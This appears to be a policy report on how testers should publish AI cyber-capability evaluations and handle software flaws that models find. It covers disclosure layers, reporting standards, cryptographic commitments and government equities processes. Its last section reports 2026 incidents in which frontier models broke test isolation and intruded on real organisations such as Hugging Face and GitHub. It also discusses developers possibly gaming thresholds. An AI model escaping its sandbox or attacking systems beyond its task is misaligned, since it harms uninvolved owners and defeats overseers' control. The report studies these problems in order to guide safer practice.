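Readers can calculate error margins for AISI's results only because AISI published how many attempts each model made. AISI also reported its own setup error, which is how readers know that the Astra models had a head start on Zero Energy. The NSA has published nothing that would let outsiders check its benchmark in this way. But a complete record of a model taking over a network could help someone attack a real one, so testers can't publish everything. If they withheld the parts of a report that attackers could use, readers would still have most of what they need.

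### The layers of a test report

| Layer | Who gains from publication | What an attacker could learn | Can the tester limit the damage later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Customers, legislators and journalists, who can then ask for the results | Very little | There is little to limit |
| Headline score | Defenders, governments and customers | Which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking | No, but the score matters less as newer models appear |
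| Design and limits of the test | Anyone who wants to judge the score | Sometimes, how to get more out of a model | Partly, by changing the next test |
| Full transcripts | Researchers looking for cheating or mistakes | Working commands, and how the model recovered from failures | No |
| Tasks | Researchers who want to repeat the test | Which skills the testers look for | Only by building new tasks |
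| Attack details | Makers of the affected software | A method to copy | Only if a fix exists and people install it |

Because a published document can't be recalled, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, treated every decision to publish as irreversible. It judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow rather than the typical harm. How long the damage lasts depends on what is published. A score is outdated within months, but an attack method remains useful until defenders have fixed the weakness everywhere.

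An attacker can use a detailed breakdown of scores to decide which model to choose. A common argument for publishing scores, that they reveal no method, is true of a single overall figure but overlooks this risk. The MLCommons benchmark gave each system an overall grade but pooled the systems' results for each type of attack and each type of harm. Separate figures would have let someone look up which system was weakest against which kind of jailbreak.

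MLCommons also withheld separate results for each system because the first version of the benchmark could not provide margins of error. Child-safety experts had advised that such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future once it can include those margins. Cyber testers have a similar problem when they divide ten or twelve attempts into smaller groups, because the breakdown may be too misleading to help defenders, even if publishing it would do no harm.

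At the other extreme, a tester might disclose only that a review took place, with its purpose and dates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sees some value in this, because outsiders at least learn that somebody independent looked. But they can't judge whether the developer dealt with any problems, and a developer could cite the review as an endorsement even if the reviewers were alarmed. The paper suggests that publishing the planned response would make the developer more accountable, and this would usually reveal nothing about how to carry out an attack.

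### What testers publish now

The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually publishes a test's score, design and limits. For Zero Energy, it published a full paper as well as a blog post. Its earlier post on Mythos Preview gave the number of runs behind each line on its charts, so readers can give less weight to results based on few runs. On The Last Ones, for example, AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million.

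CAISI's public assessments of Chinese models contain similar information, and the Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI also showed error margins. CAISI publishes much less about the American models it tests under agreements.

Outside results also reach the public through system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Cards are useful because they appear when customers are deciding whether to use the model and can present outside results alongside the developer's own tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed OpenAI's decision on the highest cyber risk level from additional tests, so readers can tell which evidence the company thought important.

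The developer edits the card, so it can shorten an outside report so much that the limitations are lost, or leave out an awkward result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn about a subtler kind of selection, in which a company reports only tests of a model with its safeguards on. This makes the model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

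A separate report by the tester makes this harder. SecureBio, for example, has released its own reports on models it tested before launch, including GPT-5.5. Irregular published its results for GPT-6 Astra by type of skill. On individual tasks, the model's success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evading detection, it was 52%, up from 51%. A combined score would have hidden that difference, which matters to a company deciding whether monitoring is still worth paying for.

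The classified US benchmark is the most secret of these, with no published scores or threshold. OpenAI has published the definition of its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

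### The Zero Energy report

AISI published its report on 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's system card. The table compares what AISI disclosed with what is missing from Zorz's and Thesis9's detailed accounts of the report.

| Layer | What AISI disclosed | Missing from both accounts |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | The three models, and that their cyber safeguards were off | The dates of the runs |
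| Headline score | Successes and attempts, with typical costs | Any comparison with other companies' models |
| Design and limits | The network's layout and main protections, the starting point, the goal, the protections AISI had switched off and the setup error | The full configuration |
| Full transcripts | A summary of how the models behaved | The transcripts |
| Tasks | A description of the range | A copy that others could run |
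| Attack details | The fields of knowledge the models used, and how the setup error helped them | The rest of the route, and the tools the models built |

AISI was right not to publish Zero Energy, because it plans to test other companies' models on it and those companies could train on a published copy. It was also right to explain the setup error, because readers would otherwise have taken the result as evidence that the models could break in from outside.

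But the report's most striking claim, that the models did original security research, is also the hardest to check. AISI wrote that this research drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography. Experts could disagree about whether it was original or a skilful combination of known techniques. To settle the question, they would have to read the transcripts, which are among the most dangerous documents AISI holds. If any of the techniques also work against products people use, the makers of those products need the details too, even if the public does not.

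It is also unclear whether AISI tested the same version of the model that OpenAI launched. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before deployment and that OpenAI had then launched the model with tighter safeguards. The safeguards don't affect AISI's result, since AISI tested with safeguards off, but any further training between the test and the launch could. A sentence on whether OpenAI had changed the model itself would have shown readers how far the result applies to the version on sale.

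### What openness achieves

Outsiders can catch errors only if they know how the tester worked. Published test conditions may also explain why two tests of GPT-6 Astra appear to disagree. Irregular wrote that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but AISI later found that the same model could take over a hardened network every time. AISI's network was hardened compared with AISI's earlier ranges, but it was not fully hardened, because it had some of its Windows protections switched off and nobody watching it. Without those details, a reader might think that one of the testers was wrong.

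The case for public accountability rests on the record of other industries. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning about safety claims that outsiders cannot examine. The example also supports some secrecy, because the official test procedure was public and Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise it and run more cleanly during the test. Independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on real roads. By analogy, a developer should have to disclose its results but should not know every test in advance.

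Publication also warns defenders, and the warning often needs little detail. Readers could follow the basic security advice that AISI published in April without seeing a transcript. More detail would help when a model does something new. If the Astra models defeated one protection easily but struggled with another, publishing that finding would show companies where to spend money. AISI could probably do this without explaining how the models got past any protection.

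Published test results are currently least useful for comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what developers had published. Reports on chemical and biological tests ranged from figures with human scores for comparison to a statement, without numbers, that experts had designed tests. Publishing more will not make comparison much easier unless companies report the same things and use similar token budgets.

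### When does publication help attackers more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe set out a way to answer this question. The paper followed a dispute over whether OpenAI should have delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2. Researchers on both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw normally publish it once the software maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that this custom depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere.

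For attackers, they ask whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether the attacker can use it. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For defenders, they ask the same two questions, and also how many more people will work on a defence after publication, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to spread.

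Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time. They thought most misuse of AI was more like the locks, because it exploits habits such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security on balance in a significant share of cases.

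Publishing details of cyber tests should help defenders more often than publishing details of voice cloning does, because the models attack digital systems, which Shevlane and Dafoe considered the easiest to repair. But the benefit depends on what the attack exploited. If a transcript shows a flaw in one product, the maker can fix it for everyone. If it shows how to move through a badly run network, thousands of organisations would have to improve their own systems, which is much harder.

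Whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway matters most for transcripts. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and produce a transcript of an attack, so AISI would reveal little by publishing its own Kimi transcripts. But AISI ran the Astra models without safeguards, which the public cannot do, so publishing those transcripts would give attackers text that OpenAI's filters are meant to keep from them.

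In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe assumed that a low-skilled attacker would struggle to apply a published method unless it came with working code. Such an attacker could now give a published transcript to an open-weight model and ask it to adapt the method to another target. The model might fail, but the Goldilocks zone probably includes more people than it did in 2020.

By the same criteria, headline scores are good candidates for publication. An attacker can't use a score to carry out an attack, and one with access to the model can soon find out that it is good at hacking. Defenders can act on a score straight away. Elicitation, which is part of the test's design, is the least clear case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods of drawing out more dangerous capability could be sensitive to share. A token budget is safe to publish, because anyone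 would guess that longer attempts succeed more often. An unusually effective set of prompts and tools could help attackers directly, so a tester might state how much it raised the score but withhold the prompts.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the popular excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Their calculation leaves out the benefits of openness beyond security, such as holding laboratories to account, so a disclosure that helps attackers slightly could still be worthwhile.

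### Leaked tasks and gamed thresholds

Publishing the tasks weakens a test even if no criminal reads them, because they can end up in a later model's training data. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be an example. The model scored only 39% on OpenAI's replacement set of recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Such a gap would be expected if the older answers had leaked, but it doesn't prove they did, because the newer flaws may have been harder and the new set was small.

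A developer that knows a numerical threshold could train a model to score just below it, or stop trying to draw out the model's abilities when it gets close. A threshold described in words carries much less of this risk. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, describes the sort of ability that would cause alarm but sets no number to stay below. The wording is vague, however, and OpenAI decides what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" one. A company under commercial pressure could interpret such a threshold in its own favor.

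### Reporting standards

Several groups have tried to specify what every report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues worked with 23 experts from government, companies and research groups to develop the STREAM standard, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. It covers the danger a test is meant to detect, how the tasks are built and scored, elicitation, the results, a human or other baseline, and how the results are interpreted. Some of its questions would be awkward for a developer to answer, such as what result would have changed the company's conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

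McCaslin and colleagues think extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. That seems right for sets of many short tasks, but it is less clear for ranges. Under STREAM, a report should include an example task and the model's response, which is easy when a tester can spare one question out of 200. A range is in effect one long task, so an example would reveal part of the test. AISI could use a range it has retired, or a section that is no longer difficult for any model.

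The Zero Energy report would satisfy several of STREAM's other requirements. AISI stated that safeguards were off, gave the number of runs, tested an older model for comparison and related the result to OpenAI's risk level. STREAM also calls for predictions of near-term performance. AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards in 2026, as Thesis9 reports, so if it published them with dates, readers could see how wrong they had been.

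Other proposals fill gaps in STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that testers explain who received the results at each stage, whether they tested earlier versions without reporting it, and what legal or strategic limits applied to publication. These explanations address the "file drawer" problem, in which readers see only the results that someone chose to release. A company could run five hacking tests and publish only the two that went well, and both reports could still be accurate. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a checklist for academic tests of commercially available models. The hope is that more specialised standards will absorb it.

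In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks testers to state the purpose of a test and the uses it is meant to inform, and to document their methods. The guidance is part of a series to which the EU's AI Office and the French and Singaporean institutes have contributed. Agreement among several governments would make their results easier to compare.

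The STREAM standard assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a well-reported test may still be a bad one. Even a report that answers every question may not allow others to repeat a test that used private tasks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) would ideally let the wider research community inspect the design, scoring and difficulty of cyber tests. Opening the newest ranges in this way would make them less useful, so they need some form of restricted access instead.

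### Delay and restricted access

Delaying publication works when a document becomes less dangerous with time. It suits details of an attack on a flaw that a software maker is about to fix, and tasks that testers are about to retire. It suits headline scores badly, because developers release new models every few weeks and a score published six months late is little use as a warning. A tester could therefore publish the score and the limits at once, and the transcripts much later. It could reasonably release the transcripts once an open-weight model can carry out the same attack, since attackers could then produce similar transcripts themselves. Based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, that might take four to seven months.

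Instead of delaying publication, testers can show the sensitive parts to fewer people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants favoured sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies, depending on those bodies' security clearance or legal duties. The participants also wanted legal protection for those who disclose, because a company may otherwise suppress evidence that could be used against it in court. Such protection should be narrow. A law could stop courts from treating publication itself as an admission of fault, but it should not excuse a company that found a danger and ignored it.

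STREAM offers a version of this for developers' reports. The developer leaves out the sensitive details, gives them to an independent body such as AISI, and prints that body's statement in the report. The statement is most useful if the reviewers describe what they saw and say whether they agreed with the conclusion. "AISI has reviewed this section" would tell readers very little. AISI cannot vouch independently for its own test, so CAISI or a few academics with security clearance could read the transcripts and publish a one-page opinion on the claim that the Astra models did original research.

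The people who restrict access also need oversight. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for dangerous information could become an excuse for hiding inconvenient results. It proposes that a committee record who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether editing would reduce the risk, what level of access applies, and when to review the decision. A public log would show the kind of material withheld, who signed the decision, and the date of the next review. Outsiders could challenge the restriction or the committee's independence.

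Keeping such a log would take AISI little effort, because it already decides what to leave out of each report. For the NSA, even a log entry might reveal that a particular model had crossed the threshold. But an entry for the framework as a whole would reveal nothing new, because the White House has already announced that the framework exists. Officials would have to explain why they are withholding the unclassified part of the framework and when they will reconsider.

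### Private tests and sealed results

Private test sets are the usual protection against leaks, and AISI, CAISI and Irregular all use them. But outsiders cannot tell whether private tasks are fair, or whether the tester has quietly changed their difficulty. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing old tasks as they introduce new ones. If the retired tasks turn out to be sound, readers have some reason to trust the current ones. This works better for short tasks than for ranges, which are expensive to replace.

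Some tasks will leak anyway. Testers can put a unique piece of text, called a "canary", in their files so that developers can recognise the files and remove them from training data. If a model can later complete the canary from memory, the tester knows that the files were in its training data. A canary depends on the developer's cooperation, and it doesn't help if somebody describes the task in their own words.

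A cryptographic commitment solves a different problem: it lets a tester keep a document secret now and prove later that nobody has changed it. Suppose AISI has finished a report *m* that it cannot yet publish. It chooses a long random string *r*, joins the two and applies a hash function *H*, which turns any file into a short code:

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*).

AISI publishes only the code, *c*. When it later releases the random string, *r*, and the report, *m*, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the code matches. Changing a single digit in the report would produce a different code, and finding another report with the same code should be practically impossible. The random string stops people using the code to guess what the report says. If AISI hashed only the number of successes in 12 attempts, without the random string, anyone could try all 13 possible answers and see which one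 produced the code.

*Evaluation Cards* lists commitments of this kind as one way to support trust when a tester cannot release everything. They would be useful for plans as well as results. AISI already drafts its claims before it gets access to a model. If it also published a code for that draft, it could later prove that it had not rewritten the claims to fit the data.

A commitment proves only that a document existed at a certain time. It does not show that the report is true, that the test took place as described, or that the tester will ever release the report. A dishonest tester could prepare two reports, one reassuring and one alarming, commit to both, and later reveal whichever was more convenient. To prevent this, a public register could accept only one commitment per test, with a date for opening it.

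Digital signatures can also prove who issued a result and that nobody has altered it since, but they are not yet normal practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined three vendors of testing services, including Amazon and Google, and found that none signs its results cryptographically. It concludes that making results verifiable by outsiders in this way still needs research. The simple commitment described above needs no such research, because the hash functions are free and widely available.

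The NSA could publish a code for its threshold before testing each generation of models. The code would reveal nothing about the threshold, but once the threshold was obsolete and declassified, anyone could use the code to check that the agency had not moved it to suit a particular developer. The agency would have to publish a new code whenever it updated the benchmark, and Congress or an inspector would have to make sure that it eventually revealed the thresholds behind the old codes.

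## What happens to real software flaws that AI models find?

Some tests ask a model to find flaws in software that people use every day, and companies also use models for this purpose. Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when. Most security researchers follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it after a fix or a deadline.

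### From discovery to publication

The finder checks that the flaw is real, works out who maintains the software, and privately tells them where the flaw is and how to trigger it. The maintainers confirm it, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. They release an update, usually with a public notice and an entry in the CVE list, the international catalogue of known flaws. Users still have to install the update, and attackers can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. Finders therefore often hold back the technical details for a few more weeks.

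If a flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all their makers and agree on one publication date. Since 2020 researchers and makers have done this through a shared system called VINCE. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA replaced VINCE on 17 September 2026 with a version it hosts itself.

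Finders usually give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw, though CERT/CC has traditionally allowed only 45. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers open-source software and closed-source software that the company has permission to examine. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity lists a 90-day window, a 45-day wait after a patch, 14-day extensions and some broader exceptions, and complains of "mixed messages". Under a plain 90-day rule, a finder who reported a flaw on 1 March 2027 could publish it on 30 May, or on 13 June with one 14-day extension.

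A deadline stops a maker from ignoring the report. But if the maker misses the deadline and the flaw is published, attackers learn about it before anyone can repair it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The system for reporting software flaws developed when finding a serious flaw took an expert days or weeks, so reports arrived slowly. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), showed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 known to be patched. By 2 November, 5,087 had been reported and 629 were known to be patched, according to Anthropic (2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported an average of about 150 flaws a week, while maintainers fixed about 23. The number without a known fix rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

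Part of that backlog is normal, because many of the reports were less than 90 days old, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But even if every known fix were for a flaw reported by 22 May, more than 900 of the flaws reported by that date would still have had no known fix over five months later. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic has removed some reports as duplicates.

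Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to check, report and patch flaws. The process can work well for a single serious flaw. Mythos Preview found one that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a genuine bank website, and Anthropic withheld its full analysis until the flaw had been patched.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger and only 217 marked as fixed. That comparison is unfair to maintainers, who have not yet been told about most of the findings. VulnCheck's figures on curl are more informative. In October Anthropic launched an opt-in service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and a volunteer may spend an evening on a false report that took the finder almost no effort.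 Of 34 published reports, curl's maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had nine still to assess.

Anthropic's reports are a small share of all the software flaws being reported. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that more than 100,000 new entries had been added to the CVE catalogue that year. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) describes record numbers of private reports on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code.

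### The chance that somebody else finds it first

Secrecy protects users only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw. If others find a flaw at an average rate of *r* per week, the probability that at least one of them has found it after *t* weeks is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*rt*).

The two rates below are illustrative, not measured.

| Time kept secret | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1% | 10% |
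| 45 days | 6% | 47% |
| 90 days | 12% | 72% |
| 180 days | 23% | 92% |

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is a reasonable risk at the lower rate if it gives the maintainers time to write a good fix, but at the higher rate, someone else will probably find the flaw well before the deadline.

Measurements from before the current models point to rates below both. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year, or *r* ≈ 0.001 a week. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the figure at 15% to 20% a year, or about 0.003 to 0.004 a week. Models have probably raised the rate, but nobody appears to have published a good measurement of the increase.

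VulnCheck saw evidence of rediscovery in Anthropic's ledger, where duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings were duplicates of the company's own. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, although the count may miss flaws that attackers use sparingly.

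The formula assumes a constant rate, but a new model can change the rate suddenly. If *r* were 0.01 for the first 45 days and 0.1 for the next 45, because a model able to find the flaw had come into wide use, the 90-day risk would be 51%. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests that maintainers who meet a 90-day deadline will usually fix a flaw before a model able to find it is free to download. But someone who already has access to the closed model could find the flaw before it is fixed, since two people who run the same model on the same code are likely to find some of the same flaws.

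Finders would help by sending a proposed fix with each report and reporting the most dangerous flaws first. Shortening every deadline would help less and would not solve the problem, because publishing an unfixed flaw ensures that attackers know about it.

### Three disclosures in 2026

In three cases in 2026, the details came out at different times and with different costs.

| Case | In use? | What became public | Who had to act |
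|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No | The attack | HAWK's designers |
| Cryptography, December | Yes | That weaknesses exist, but no algorithm or method | Anyone using the affected algorithms |
| PHP, October | Yes, on most websites | Word of the flaws, before the fixes | PHP's developers, then website operators |

Mythos Preview developed an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and was a candidate in NIST's process for choosing new standards. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), along with an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

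Publishing the attack on HAWK was clearly the right choice, because there were no users to protect and the purpose of the NIST process is to find weak designs before anyone relies on them. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Publication also let others check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code for an attack like this against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Willison (2026) quotes Green as saying that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", since the world is only now moving to the new algorithms.

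Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding the methods and the dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

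Coordinated disclosure does not fit this case well because no single maker can patch a piece of mathematics. Every organisation that relies on it has to move to a different algorithm, which takes years for many of them. Both companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. The end of June is about 30 weeks after the statement, and over that period the formula gives a 26% chance of rediscovery at the lower illustrative rate and 95% at the higher one. If the method had been published, nobody would have needed to rediscover it.

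Withholding so much also caused problems. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement by three federal bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat (*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, in The Rupture Brief, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. An organisation that does not know which algorithm is weak cannot decide which systems to move first. Independent cryptographers cannot check the claim, although Britain's cyber agency confirmed, after a briefing from the US government, that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The announcement also gives rivals a reason to look harder, so it may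 have raised *r*.

Withholding the methods looks right on balance. The case for withholding the names is weaker. It depends on how much a name would help a skilled attacker, and outsiders cannot judge that.

Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit the code of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and privately reported two critical flaws. Word leaked early, and PHP's developers rushed out emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a government web server without a password, and federal agencies had until 29 October to apply the fixes, according to DiMolfetta's *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website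 security flaws* (2026).

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (2026). The private reports were still worthwhile, because the developers could release fixes soon after the leak. But website operators lost the chance to prepare quietly, and a hurried fix gets less testing. Once attackers learn from a rumour which software is affected, they can use a capable model to search its code. A plan for coordinated disclosure therefore needs to cover leaks, for example with a fix that developers can release within hours, even if it is incomplete.

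### The American clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws so that organisations don't duplicate each other's work, confirm the flaws, and help set the order in which makers fix them and distribute the patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

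The Trump administration announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said it had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* also described it as already operating, inside the Treasury. Gold Eagle has a coordinating role and cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

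A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that the clearinghouse's value was still unclear. Reports were to arrive through VINCE, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure company Luta Security, said that CERT/CC did not have enough funded analysts for a programme of that size. Reports could then wait for weeks or months, and the longer they wait, the greater the risk that someone else finds the same flaws. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target" for attackers.

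Companies also have reasons to hesitate before reporting flaws. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Most finders will probably keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. Industry has also set up several hubs of its own, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites.

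The clearinghouse looks most useful after a fix exists, because the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and could tell a water company which of a hundred updates to install first. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that such a programme needs basic internal processes that the US government and most private organisations still lack. Moussouris wanted the Treasury to set a baseline so outsiders could later see whether the programme had helped. Useful figures would include the number of flaws received, the share confirmed and the median time to a fix.

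### When a government keeps a flaw to itself

A government that learns of a flaw can tell the software's maker about it or use it to spy on others. Intelligence agencies call the competing interests "equities", and the United States and Britain each have a procedure for weighing them.

The White House published the American rules in November 2017 as the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, decides whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for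 intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. It reconsiders each flaw kept secret every year.

GCHQ published the British procedure in 2018. Its starting point is that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, and a more senior board takes the cases the panel cannot settle. The chief executive of NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that oversees the process. GCHQ reviews retained flaws at least once a year.

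Testing AI models complicates both procedures. When the NSA tests whether an unreleased model can find zero-days, it may learn of a real flaw in a real product. The agency may want to use that flaw, but it also runs the secretariat of the process that decides whether to disclose it and advises the clearinghouse meant to get it fixed. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, does not mention the equities process. It allows for nondisclosure requirements when companies share their models, and the 2017 charter recognises that agreements with private partners can restrict what the government discloses. Such an agreement could therefore keep the government from disclosing a flaw found with a company's model.

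Britain separates the roles a little better, since AISI runs the tests and is outside GCHQ. But AISI is advised by NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, so anything NCSC staff learn reaches an organisation that also collects intelligence.

Better models should strengthen the case for disclosure. At the rates measured in 2017, a government that kept a flaw secret for a year ran a risk of about 6% to 20% that somebody else would find it. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 a week, the risk would be over 99%. Models also make it easier for an agency to replace any flaw it discloses. However, an agency might instead use each flaw quickly while it still works, which would leave the public exposed in the meantime. Governments could remove much of the conflict by requiring testers to report any flaw found during a model test to the software's maker, unless officials outside the testing agency grant an exception.

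### Did the NSA ask companies to stop?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, and nobody involved had publicly confirmed or denied it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which also named no sources, reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

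On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial could be true even if the NSA had made a request about one subject. Such a request probably happened in some form, since two news organisations reported it and the NSA did not deny it when it could easily have done so. Whether the companies complied is much less certain. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that they did not fully agree with a pause.

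The NSA had a respectable reason to ask, since a stolen method would be as dangerous as a published one. It also had a less public interest, because foreign governments use some of the same cryptography and a weakness known only to American companies and the NSA would help it spy on them. On 2 December the agency issued a warning that urged a faster move to the new standards. Foreign governments can follow that advice too, which is evidence against the suspicion that the NSA wanted to keep the weakness for itself. But while the names of the algorithms stay secret, outsiders cannot tell how far the NSA prioritised defence over spying.

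## What happens when a test harms real systems?

In 2026, several frontier models broke into computers during hacking tests, though the computers' owners had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed such incidents between July and September, and AISI reported one of its own. Two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins until then.

### The incidents of 2026

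The table lists the incidents in the order in which they became public.

| Who ran the test | Models | What failed | Victims | Discovery and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Isolation, which the models broke | Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | A faulty set-up left the internet open | Three organisations, and others that ran a malicious package | The earliest dates from April; Anthropic found all three on 24 July and published on 30 July |
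| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI had opened the internet on purpose, with too few limits | GitHub, some of its users and others | It began on 25 July; AISI found it on 28 July and published on 4 August |
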